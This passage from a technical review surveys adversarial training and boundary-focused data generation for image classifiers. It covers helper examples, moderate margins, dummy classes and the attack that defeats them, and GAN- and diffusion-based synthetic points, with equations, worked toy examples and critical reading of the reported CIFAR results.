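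Some evidence counts against removing or softening hard examples. Weight perturbation, one of the two remedies that Hameed and Buesser tested, is based on the idea that robust overfitting comes from examples whose loss is already small. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it worked slightly better than temporal ensembling, which targets examples with a high loss. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, augment hard examples instead of removing or softening them. They report that on CIFAR-10 this improved average robustness by 2.1% and the robustness of the weakest class by 4.5%. Augmentation may succeed where repetition fails because several different versions of a hard image are more difficult to memorize than one. Testing this would require applying both treatments to the same hard images.

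## Adding points beyond the boundary to stop it moving too far

A smaller perturbation or a softer label weakens the push on the boundary. One can also counter that push by adding a point beyond the adversarial example and giving it another class's label. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) proposed this in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, after examining how adversarial training changes a deep network's boundary. They found that adversarial training widens the margin along certain adversarial directions more than is warranted, and they attribute the drop in clean accuracy to this excess.

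### Margins larger than robustness needs

To detect an excess, one has to measure the distance to the boundary along a single chosen direction. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, build on the same finding and define the margin of $x$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 as

$$m(x, v) = \min |a| \quad \text{such that} \quad x + a v \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

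An image's adversarial direction $v$ is the direction of the perturbation $\delta$ that PGD finds for it. To withstand that perturbation, the network needs a margin along $v$ slightly longer than $\delta$. Moving the boundary further, from 1.1ε to 3ε for example, adds nothing to robust accuracy against an attacker with the same budget. It also takes space from a neighbouring class, some of whose clean images may lie there.

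Liang and colleagues trained networks with increasingly large budgets. Each increase improved robust accuracy by less than the one before, while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this partly to the uniform budget, which gives more and more images an excessive margin, especially those near the boundary. Their results fit that explanation, but a shortage of data or a conflict between the classes would produce the same pattern.

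MMA and DyART already stop rewarding increases in an image's margin once it reaches a ceiling, but neither adds anything to pull the boundary back if the margin exceeds that ceiling.

### How a helper example works

Helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, does add such a pull. It needs a standard model, which one trains first on clean images. The robust network then learns from each batch as follows:

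1. Run PGD against the current network to find a perturbation $\delta$ for each image $x$. The adversarial example is $x + \delta$.
2. Place a helper example at $x + 2\delta$, in the same direction and twice as far away.
3. Run the standard model on the adversarial example $x + \delta$, and use the class it predicts, $\hat{y}$, as the helper's label.
4. Add the helper's loss, with weight $\gamma$, to the TRADES loss and update the network.

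The full objective, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* also sets out, is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ L(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i) \,\|\, f(x_i + \delta_i)\big) + \gamma\, L(f(x_i + 2\delta_i), \hat{y}_i) \Big]$$

The weight $\beta$ plays the same role as $1/\lambda$ in TRADES, and HAT reduces to TRADES when $\gamma = 0$. The example commands in Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, use $\gamma = 0.5$, with $\beta = 2.5$ for CIFAR-10 training without extra data and $\beta = 3.5$ with extra data.

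In the one-dimensional example, the clean point is at 0.2 and the perturbation is −0.5, so the helper goes at −0.8. It has label 0 and weight 0.5, and its gradient is added to the same training step. (The example keeps plain cross-entropy for the perturbed copy, where HAT would use the TRADES term.) With the helper, $b$ rises to 0.281 instead of 0.323, $w$ falls to 1.937 instead of 1.903, and the boundary moves to −0.145 instead of −0.170. The class 0 point at −0.25 keeps a margin of 0.105, compared with 0.080 without the helper, and the point under attack still gains most of the margin it would gain without the helper.

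The helper has little effect in this step because the classifier is already mostly right at −0.8, where it gives class 1 a probability of only 0.17. The effect grows as the boundary approaches the helper. If the clean point, its perturbed copy and the helper were the whole training set, continued training would move the boundary towards −0.55, halfway between the copy and the helper. The clean point's margin would then be 0.75, or one and a half times the budget. Without the helper, that set would contain nothing to stop the boundary from moving further.

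### When a wrong label is useful

On CIFAR images with the usual budget, the helper differs from the original by up to 16/255 per pixel value. A person would usually still see the original class, so the helper's label is wrong as a description of the picture, and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call these examples "wrongly labelled". The label is useful because of its effect on the boundary. The adversarial example has the original class as its label at distance ε and the helper has another class at 2ε, so training on both favours a boundary somewhere between the two.

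The standard model is used to choose which class should get the region beyond the boundary. Its clean accuracy is high, so its decision regions are a reasonable guide to where clean images of other classes lie. For some boundary samples, the helper's label may even be correct. If the true border between the classes is less than ε from the sample, the adversarial example has already crossed it. Keeping the original label there is then an error, which the helper partly offsets.

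The same label does harm if the attacker has a larger budget than the one used in training. A network trained with HAT at 8/255 learns to give the wrong answer at 16/255 in the directions an attacker would choose. Using HAT therefore requires knowing the attacker's budget fairly well in advance, whereas ordinary adversarial training does not discourage a larger margin.

A second risk is that PGD attacks the robust network, so the standard model may still predict the original class at $x + \delta$. The helper then gets the original label and pushes the boundary further out. In the one-dimensional example, a helper at −0.8 with label 1 would move the boundary to −0.31 in a single step, almost twice as far as without a helper. This is harmless if no other class lies in that direction, but if one does and the standard model has missed it, HAT produces the excess margin it is meant to prevent.

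### What helper examples gain

The table gives results from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's repository, in per cent. PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of ResNet-18, and the WideResNets are larger.

| Data set | Extra training images | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 84.90 | 49.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 12/255 | ResNet-18 | 79.30 | 33.47 |
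| SVHN | None | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 93.08 | 52.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 52.60 | 18.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled by a model | 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 89.02 | 57.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled by a model | 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 91.47 | 62.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 86.86 | 57.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.16 | 60.97 |
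| CIFAR-100 | Generated | 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 62.21 | 31.16 |

The rows with extra images also use longer training and averaged weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. These rows don't show that helper examples add robustness either. With the model-labelled images, robust accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points below the result that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli were building on. They attribute the gap to a different set of extra images.

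TRADES is the most informative comparison for HAT because their objectives differ only in the helper term. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* trained a WideResNet-34-10 with both methods, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10, HAT was 1.1 points more accurate on clean images (87.0% against 85.9%) and 0.3 points more robust under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was again slightly more robust, but its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. One possible reason is that HAT's helper labels come from a standard model. A model of this kind gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 images right but only 79% of CIFAR-100 images, so its labels are less reliable on CIFAR-100.

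Liang and colleagues measured a much larger gain in clean accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 81.6% with TRADES to 86.0% with HAT, while robust accuracy fell by one point. They ran TRADES with a robustness weight of 6, whereas the HAT repository uses 2.5 for this network. If they also used 2.5 for HAT, part of the gain comes from the lower weight rather than the helpers. The evidence seems to support a modest benefit on CIFAR-10 well, but not a general one.

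*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) lists HAT at 84.86% clean and 48.85% robust accuracy in a comparison of WideResNet-34-10 networks. These figures are nearly the same as the repository's result for the much smaller ResNet-18, so the HAT entry may not be directly comparable with the others.

### Keeping margins moderate without helpers

Liang and colleagues try to avoid the excess from the start. Their method, moderate-margin adversarial training or MMAT, sets each image's budget with the help of a network that has already gone through adversarial training at 8/255. They estimate margins under that network with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards its nearest part. The budgets are then:

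- zero for images that the network misclassifies;
- for the 40% of correctly classified images nearest the boundary, the largest margin in that group;
- for the next 30%, the average margin in that group;
- for the farthest 30%, the smallest margin in that group.

To save computation, their experiments use the network's largest logit instead of the margin. Images with a largest logit of up to 2 get a budget of 5/255, those between 2 and 6 get 10/255, and the rest get 15/255. The largest logit is a cruder guide than the logit margin because it ignores how close the second-largest logit is. The method also gives many images a much larger budget than usual, so "moderate" applies mainly to images near the boundary.

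The loss on an image $x$ with perturbed copy $x'$ is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{c \neq y} p_c(x')\Big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \big\| z^t(x) - z(x) \big\|_2^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $z$ is the vector of logits. The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of its strongest rival. The last keeps the logits on the clean image close to those of a teacher, $z^t$, a network trained adversarially with a budget of only 6/255. The teacher has a purpose similar to that of HAT's standard model, since both supply information about a boundary that moved less. But the teacher acts on clean images, while HAT uses its standard model to label points beyond the adversarial example.

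With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MMAT reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 48.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.5% and 47.7% for plain adversarial training. On SVHN, it gained one point of clean accuracy and two of robust accuracy. Liang and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each network, which slightly inflates these figures.

In their tests of the settings, raising the budget of the lowest group from 3/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 55.2% to 55.7%. Raising that group's threshold on the largest logit from 2 to 4, which puts more images in the group, lowered robust accuracy from 55.6% to 52.1% and raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 87.7%. The number of images given a small budget therefore mattered more than the size of that budget. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that weaker perturbation of boundary samples hardly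 affects robustness, but it also suggests that the finding holds only while the group is small.

### Giving adversarial examples their own classes

HAT and MMAT require the network to put a clean image and its adversarial example in the same class. Levi and Kontorovich's double boundary adversarial training (DBAT) drops that requirement by doubling the number of classes. A network for CIFAR-10, for example, has an extra class for adversarial cats, another for adversarial trucks and so on. Clean images keep their labels, and an adversarial example made from class $y$ gets the label $y + C$, where $C$ is the original number of classes. When the network is in use, a prediction of $y + C$ counts as $y$.

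During training, the attack targets a randomly chosen wrong class for each image, because an untargeted attack might only move an image from "cat" to "adversarial cat", which doesn't change the prediction once those two classes are merged.

Levi and Kontorovich argue that two simple regions can be easier to learn than one complicated region. Their argument uses the VC dimension $V$, a measure of how complex a family of classifiers is. Suppose that one trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of $k$ classes on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1 - \omega$, the gap between training error and true error is at most

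$$c\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\omega)}{n}}$$

for every class, where $c$ is a constant. If each region is the union of two simpler ones with dimension $V/2$, the bound becomes

$$c\sqrt{\frac{V/2 + \log(2k/\omega)}{n}}$$

Doubling the number of classes adds only $\log 2$, or about 0.7, while the first term halves. However, the argument is about ordinary error and assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbations before seeing any data. An attacker who responds to the finished network breaks that assumption, which Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge is not entirely realistic.

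The perturbed copies of the class 1 point at 0.2 and the class 0 point at −0.1 swapped sides, to −0.3 and 0.4. With four classes, each of these four points gets its own interval, and all four predictions are correct after the merge. But class 1 now consists of two intervals with a class 0 interval between them, so an attacker can still succeed by moving the class 1 point from 0.2 to −0.1 instead of all the way to −0.3. Extra classes make a fixed set of adversarial examples easy to fit, but clean images of other classes still lie within the attacker's reach.

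DBAT's results on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. With a WideResNet-34-10, it reached 95.0% clean accuracy, close to a standard model's 95.4% and ten points above plain adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 54.6% under PGD, the kind of attack used in training, but only 40.1% under AutoAttack, where plain adversarial training reached 51.5%. Giving the adversarial classes eight times the weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.6%. On CIFAR-100, DBAT's clean accuracy was 75.2%, 18 points above plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 18.2%, six points below.

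These combinations are useful for someone who can't give up clean accuracy. DBAT also did better than the other methods in the comparison on images with noise, blur or simulated weather, by about 8 points on average for CIFAR-10. But like earlier methods, it trades robustness for accuracy, with a different balance between the two.

### Soft labels for the extra classes, and a stronger attack

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also double the number of classes. They compared four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that for more than 80% of test images, either all four withstood the attack or all four failed. They take the shared failures as evidence that requiring a network to give every adversarial example its original class is too strict. The overlap could equally mean that some images lie close to the true boundary between classes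 or that all four networks lacked the same training data.

Giving clean and adversarial images entirely separate labels turned out to be brittle. In a trial of that design, accuracy was high under the ten-step PGD attack used in training and collapsed under AutoAttack. Their method, DUCAT, therefore splits each label between the original class and its extra "dummy" class. With weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the targets are

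| Training image | Probability for $y$ | Probability for $y + C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $\beta_1$ | $1 - \beta_1$ |
| Adversarial | $1 - \beta_2$ | $\beta_2$ |

and the larger share goes to the original class for clean images and to the dummy class for adversarial ones. The network can then treat the other member of the pair as an acceptable second choice.

In the reported results, adding DUCAT to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. Adding it to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by two points and barely changed robustness. On CIFAR-100, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 14 points, with almost no change in robustness.

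The robustness gain on CIFAR-10 did not survive a better attack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that AutoAttack tries to make any other score exceed the score of the true class. Against DUCAT, the easiest way to do that is to raise the score of the matching dummy class, and the merge then restores the correct answer. A real success has to satisfy

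$$\max(z^y, z^{y+C}) < \max_{c \notin \{y,\, y+C\}} z^c$$

so their attack lowers both scores at once and adjusts how much weight each receives. DUCAT's robust accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.5%, well below the 46.7% that plain adversarial training had achieved without dummy classes. The exact figure depends on the length of the attack: a separate comparison by Yu and colleagues gives 35.6% for a version with 100 steps and 26.4% for one with 1,000.

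Wang and colleagues note that the merge happens outside the network, which makes it harder for real attackers to exploit. Levi and Kontorovich measured how DBAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies with what the attacker knows. It was 50.3% against an attacker who knew the network but not the merge, 47.8% against one who had to guess how the merge worked, and 40.1% against one with full access. They describe the last attacker as the least realistic. But the merged classifier has the same decision boundary whatever the attacker knows, and a failed attack doesn't mean the boundary is farther from the images. The figures for the best-informed attacker are therefore the right ones for judging where extra classes place the boundary.

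## Generating new examples close to the boundary

Most of the added points discussed so far have been perturbed copies of training images, but one can also generate entirely new examples near the boundary. This idea is older than adversarial training and was first used for data sets in which one class is rare.

### Balancing a rare class

Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE, the "synthetic minority over-sampling technique", in 2002. It picks a rare-class point and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class, then places a new rare-class point somewhere on the line between them. Borderline-SMOTE, introduced in 2005, interpolates only near rare-class points that a classifier is likely to get wrong, according to *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026).

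Class imbalance can push the boundary towards the rare class. For example, suppose the two classes follow bell curves on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, with the common class centred at 0 and the rare class at 2. The training set has 90 common points and 10 rare ones. The boundary with the fewest errors is at 2.10, where the two curves, scaled by their numbers of points, have the same height. This is beyond the centre of the rare class, so the classifier gets 98% of common inputs right but only 46% of rare ones.

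If we add 80 rare points that follow the same curve as the real ones, the rare curve becomes nine times as tall. The boundary, where the two curves cross, moves left to 1.00, which is a shift of more than one standard deviation towards the common class. The classifier then gets 84% of each class right. On the original mixture of 90 to 10, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 84%, so the shift is worthwhile only if a mistake on a rare example matters more than a mistake on a common one.

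Many of the 80 points lie far to the right and have little effect on the decision boundary. Borderline-SMOTE generates its points around the crossing, where each one moves the boundary more.

Neither method aims at robustness. In this example, every bit of margin that the rare class gains comes from the common class.

### Generators aimed at the boundary

Interpolation works poorly for images because a point halfway between two photographs usually looks like a double exposure. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces more realistic candidates. It consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives the class that the image should show.

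Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, added a penalty that drives the generator towards images about which a given classifier is undecided. The generator's loss becomes

$$L_G + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, P_\theta(y|x)\big)\big]$$

where $L_G$ is the ordinary generator loss, $U$ gives every class the same probability, and $P_\theta(y|x)$ is the classifier's prediction for the generated image $x$. The first term keeps the image close to real members of the requested class, and a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the boundary. With ten classes, the penalty asks for more than the boundary requires, because it is lowest when all ten classes tie and not just the top two.

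The method trains a GAN while keeping an already trained classifier fixed. The GAN then generates images, each labelled with the class requested from the generator, and the classifier trains further on a mixture of these and clean images. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Sun and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Defensive distillation is an older defence that retrains a network on soft labels from a previous round of training. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it.

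| Network | Clean | PGD, 8 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 76.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| Boundary conditional GAN | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.7 |

The last row is hard to believe. If 80.2% were the true robust accuracy at the usual budget, a modest network from 2019 would be about five points more robust than the best CIFAR-10 model in the VanillaBench comparison. The 80.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack is even stranger. Sun and colleagues define that attack with no limit on the size of the change, and a large enough change can turn any image into a picture of something else. A working attack should therefore succeed on nearly every image, so the 80.7% probably measures how often the search failed. Attacks can easily fail this way, as the row for defensive distillation shows,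 with 75.1% accuracy under one attack and zero under another. All the attacks in the study rely on the network's gradients, and AutoAttack, which includes one that doesn't, appeared a year later.

The argument for generating points along the boundary is that they cover almost all directions, while an attack finds an adversarial example in only one. But the generated points don't belong to any particular image, and an added point moves the boundary mainly nearby. They would therefore have to lie densely around every image to protect it as well as its own adversarial copy does, which is hard to achieve in 3,072 dimensions.

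LADDER, from Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, makes each generated image from a real one. It needs a trained network and its training images, and it returns a retrained network:

1. Record the latent features $z$ of each image, meaning the numbers that enter the network's last layer.
2. In that latent space, fit a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. Its normal $d$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary.
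3. Move the features along the normal to $z + t\beta d$, where $t$ is the step length and $\beta$ weights the features by importance.
4. Turn the moved features back into an image, using a generator trained to reconstruct images from their features.
5. Retrain the network on clean and generated images, normally with equal weight. The generated ones keep their original labels.

Zhou and colleagues use the support vector machine's boundary in place of the network's own. They justify this with an earlier proof that the last layer of a network trained with cross-entropy converges to a support vector machine.

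On CIFAR-10, LADDER reached 85.9% clean accuracy, compared with 89.0% for ordinary training and 79.1% for adversarial training with PGD. The main robustness tests used adversarial examples made without access to the network under test, which are much easier to withstand. Even so, on examples made with AutoAttack, accuracy was 47.8% for LADDER, 42.3% for ordinary training and 69.4% for PGD training. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues also ran attacks with full access to the network. Under PGD, LADDER's accuracy was 9.0%, compared with 76.3% for a network trained on single-step adversarial examples.

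They nevertheless rank LADDER first in that test because they average each method's rank over several attacks. A narrow lead under a weak attack counts as much as a 67-point deficit under a strong one. Judging by the accuracies, LADDER appears to keep more clean accuracy than adversarial training but lose most of the robustness.

One likely reason is that a step in latent space has no fixed size in pixels, so the generated image can differ from the original by far more than the perturbation budget. Zhou and colleagues leave the relation between latent steps and pixel changes to future work. On SVHN, stepping in a random direction instead of along the boundary normal lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 90.1%, but on MNIST both directions achieved the same average rank.

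### Midpoints between vulnerable images

Instead of training a generator, one can combine the images that proved vulnerable a moment ago. CODA, the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training*, proposed, uses information from the previous epoch to generate data close to the boundary. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had described a very similar method, guided interpolation or GIF. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, call an image "attackable" if its adversarial copy fools the current network. GIF runs inside ordinary adversarial training and keeps a list of these images:

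1. At the start of an epoch, take random pairs from the previous epoch's list and average each pair pixel by pixel. The label of the average is half one class and half the other.
2. Fill each batch half with original images and half with these midpoints, run PGD on all of them, and update the network.
3. Put every original image for which the attack succeeded on the list for the next epoch.

Ordinary mixing of two inputs chooses both the pairs and the proportions at random. With GIF's choices, nearly 90% of the midpoints stayed attackable throughout training. A midpoint is attackable if the attack can make the network predict a class that neither source image belongs to.

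Chen and colleagues want more attackable data because the attackable share of the original training images drops sharply after the first cut in the learning rate, just when robust test accuracy starts to fall. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attackable share is 100% minus robust training accuracy. A drop in that share is therefore a rise in robust training accuracy, which is half of the definition of robust overfitting and can't also explain it.

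The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The first two columns are for the best epoch of each run.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 81.72 | 47.25 | 43.28 |
| with GIF | 81.59 | 47.91 | 45.59 |
| Adversarial training, WRN-32-10 | 86.73 | 50.96 | 45.82 |
| with GIF | 86.49 | 51.92 | 46.70 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 52.54 | 50.09 |
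| with GIF | 83.64 | 53.37 | 53.08 |

At the best epoch, GIF raises robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points. For ResNet-18 and TRADES, the gain is larger at the last epoch, so part of the benefit comes from reducing the decline in robust accuracy late in training, which early stopping would achieve with less computation.

PGD again overstates GIF's gain in robustness. With ResNet-18, the gain was 2.5 points under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack. When Chen and colleagues added GIF to GAIRAT, the gain was 8.3 points under PGD and 2.6 under AutoAttack. Still, GIF's small gains are better supported than those of the boundary conditional GAN or LADDER, because they remain under a strong attack with full access to the network.

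### Filling gaps near the boundary

The newest methods mostly pursue clean accuracy when real images are scarce, and their authors did not test them against adversarial attacks. LiBaGS, which Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, introduced in May 2026, doesn't generate anything itself. It takes a pool of candidates from any generator and decides which ones to keep. A candidate should be near the boundary, resemble real data, and lie where real data are thin. The first two requirements go into an importance score

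$$r(z) = e^{-\Delta(z)^2 / 2\tau^2} \; u(z) \; b(z)$$

where $z$ is the candidate's feature vector, $\Delta$ is the gap between its two highest class probabilities and $\tau$ sets how wide a strip around the boundary counts. The factor $u$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $b$ runs from 0 for an unrealistic candidate to 1 for a realistic one.

The third requirement enters through an assumption about errors. Moturu and colleagues suppose that the error in a small region is proportional to $r$ divided by the number of real and synthetic points there. Minimizing the total error for a fixed number of synthetic points then gives each candidate the score

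$$G(z) = \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{r(z)}{\lambda}} - n\hat{p}(z)\right\}$$

Here $n\hat{p}(z)$ estimates how many real points already cover the region, and $\lambda$ depends on how many synthetic points there are to place. If the square-root term is 10 for two candidates, but $n\hat{p}(z)$ is 4 for the first and 12 for the second, their scores are 6 and 0, whereas a rule based on uncertainty alone would score them equally.

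This model also determines how many points to add. If a region has real coverage $c$ and already contains $t$ synthetic points, adding another lowers its error by $r / \big((c+t)(c+t+1)\big)$. With $c = 1$, the first point lowers the error by $r/2$, the second by $r/6$ and the third by $r/12$. LiBaGS avoids near-duplicates and stops adding points when the largest remaining reduction falls below a threshold.

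Moturu and colleagues tested it on two interlocking crescents of points, on handwritten 3s and 8s, and on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with only 25 real images per class. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Added points | Crescents | 3s and 8s | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 93.9 | 80.4 |
| SMOTE | 89.6 | 94.4 | – |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 91.2 | 94.0 | – |
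| Random candidates | 93.0 | 94.9 | 81.2 |
| Most uncertain candidates | 94.3 | 93.9 | 80.8 |
| LiBaGS | 94.5 | 95.4 | 81.6 |

LiBaGS has the highest average in every column, but randomly chosen candidates from the same pool achieve between two thirds and three quarters of its gain. The remaining gain is small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 1.6 to 3.2 points for LiBaGS. The comparison with SMOTE is also uneven, because SMOTE used only the training points, whereas the candidate pool for the digits included real examples held back from training.

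Targeting the boundary worked most clearly on the crescents, a task that Moturu and colleagues had built with a gap in the real data exactly at the boundary. On the digits, choosing the most uncertain candidates was no better than adding no data.

### Steering a diffusion model

Selection is limited by the quality of the pool, so other researchers change the generator. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The simplest way to target the boundary with a diffusion model is to find the real images that the current classifier gets wrong and generate variants of only those. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes this method in its review of the field.

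Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*, go further and retrain the diffusion model with a reward. The reward uses the rule that a training step on one example helps another when their gradients point in similar directions. For two classes, it is

$$\frac{(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average similarities between the gradient of the generated images and the gradients of validation images from each class, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances. The reward is high when a step on the generated images would clearly help one class and hurt the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the diffusion model to produce more such images.

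This method may not produce examples near the boundary. Kim and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, the point with the largest difference between the averages is close to the mean of all validation points, which usually lies between the classes. But in that model, the similarity between two gradients depends only on the inputs and their labels, so the best point is the same wherever the classifier's boundary is. They offer the proof as intuition for deep networks. In their measurements, generated images of different classes became more alike as the reward rose. The correlation between reward and validation loss was −0.24, which is weak but in the hoped-for direction.

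For each of three medical data sets, they started with 16 or 32 real images per class and added 500 generated images to each class. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Average AUC rose from 0.873 to 0.894 for the type of network that had supplied the gradients, and from 0.842 to 0.882 for a ResNet-18, which had not supplied any.

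Kim and colleagues also report better robustness, measured as AUC on images with random noise, blur or heavy compression. AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.834 on skin images and from 0.761 to 0.819 on breast scans, but fell from 0.907 to 0.893 on chest X-rays. These results provide little evidence about robustness to attacks, which are much harder to withstand than random changes.

*ScoreMix* (Rahimi and Marcel, 2026) needs neither a reward nor outside data. Its diffusion model learns from 160,000 photographs to generate the face of each of 10,000 people. To make a new face, the method picks two people and, at every denoising step, averages the directions the model would take for each. The resulting faces lie near the original recognition network's boundary between the two people. Training on them raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points across eight face-recognition benchmarks.

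Pairs of people who were very different by the network's measure worked better than similar pairs, by up to 3 points on average. This doesn't fit well with the idea that new examples help most where classes nearly touch. Rahimi and Marcel suggest the reason is that an imperfect generator can't reproduce the subtle differences between people who look alike.

### The label of a boundary point

An adversarial example's label is well supported because a real image with that label lies within the perturbation budget, but a generated boundary point has no such neighbour. The classifier is uncertain about the point by design, and the generator may have drifted away from the intended class. Sun and colleagues attribute the small loss of clean accuracy with their GAN to images that didn't match the requested class. In one of LADDER's illustrations, a handwritten 2 gradually turns into a 3. Zhou and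 colleagues remark that even people would find the images in the middle hard to judge, yet the training procedure labels them all as 2s. As the blends of Kienitz and colleagues showed, the label can determine whether such a point helps or harms.

LiBaGS softens the label near the boundary. It blends the generator's label $e_c$, which puts all probability on class $c$, with the prediction $\pi$ of a scoring model trained on the real data:

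$$\tilde{y} = (1 - a)\, e_c + a\, \pi \qquad a = e^{-\Delta^2/2\tau^2}$$

On the boundary itself, $\Delta = 0$ and $a = 1$, so the label is just the scoring model's own prediction. This protects against confident mistakes, but it also removes most of the point's force. With cross-entropy, a training point pushes the scores in proportion to the difference between its label and the current prediction, which for the scoring model is

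$$\tilde{y} - \pi = (1 - a)(e_c - \pi)$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ and the scoring model gives 45% cat and 55% dog to a candidate generated as a cat. Then $a$ is 0.88 and the soft label is 51% cat. The soft label's push towards "cat" is 0.06, compared with 0.55 for a hard label. If the model scored the two classes equally, the soft label's push would be zero.

LiBaGS trains its final classifier on the real and selected points together, so a soft label of this kind mainly trains that classifier to be as uncertain as the scoring model was. Any new information about where the boundary should be has to come from the generator's label, which has the least weight near the boundary, where LiBaGS selects points. Moturu and colleagues prove that the soft label's error is at most the weighted average of the errors of the generator's label and the scoring model's prediction, but this bound is reassuring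 only if at least one of the two is reliable near the boundary.

ScoreMix treats each pair of people as a new person, so no mixed face has to count as either of its sources. With $l$ people and $m$ pairs, the network trains with $l + m$ classes. This suits face recognition, where the finished system compares the features of two photographs and no longer needs the classes. An ordinary classifier would have to translate the extra classes back into the original ones, and an attacker can exploit that step, as DUCAT's dummy classes showed.

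### Points that pull the boundary the wrong way

A correctly labeled boundary point may still not help. In July 2026, Terven and colleagues reported a failure on data where some classes are much rarer than others, the problem SMOTE was designed for. They used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. They started with a network whose training loss already corrected for class size. Retraining only its last layer, on batches drawn equally from all classes, raised accuracy on the rarest classes (those with at most 20 images) from 19.9% to 25.1%.

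They then tried to improve on this with synthetic points in the network's feature space. For each training image, the method finds the wrong class with the highest score. It moves the image's features towards a typical example of that class, searches for the point where the two classes' scores are equal, and adds a little noise. The training loss then penalizes the network unless the correct class scores higher at that point by at least a set amount.

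The first version failed because the required lead was on the scale of the raw similarity between features and class, but the loss compared it with logits, which are 30 times larger. When the new loss term switched on, overall accuracy fell from about 40% to 24%.

With the scale corrected, training was stable, but accuracy on the rarest classes fell from 25.1% to 20.7%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Giving the synthetic points less weight or shortening the search did not restore accuracy on those classes.

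Terven and colleagues blame the choice of rival class. For an image of a rare class, the highest-scoring wrong class is often a common one, so the synthetic point ends up beside a region full of common-class examples. Training the classifier to label that point as the rare class pulls the rare class towards that region.

With only two classes, as in the bell curves, such a pull would help the rare class. The result differs here, probably because each rare class has 99 alternatives instead of one. The last layer represents each class by a vector of fixed length and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the input's features. Turning a rare class's vector towards a common class lets the classifier recognise more rare images on that side, but it also turns the vector away from rare images on other sides, which can then be assigned to a third class.

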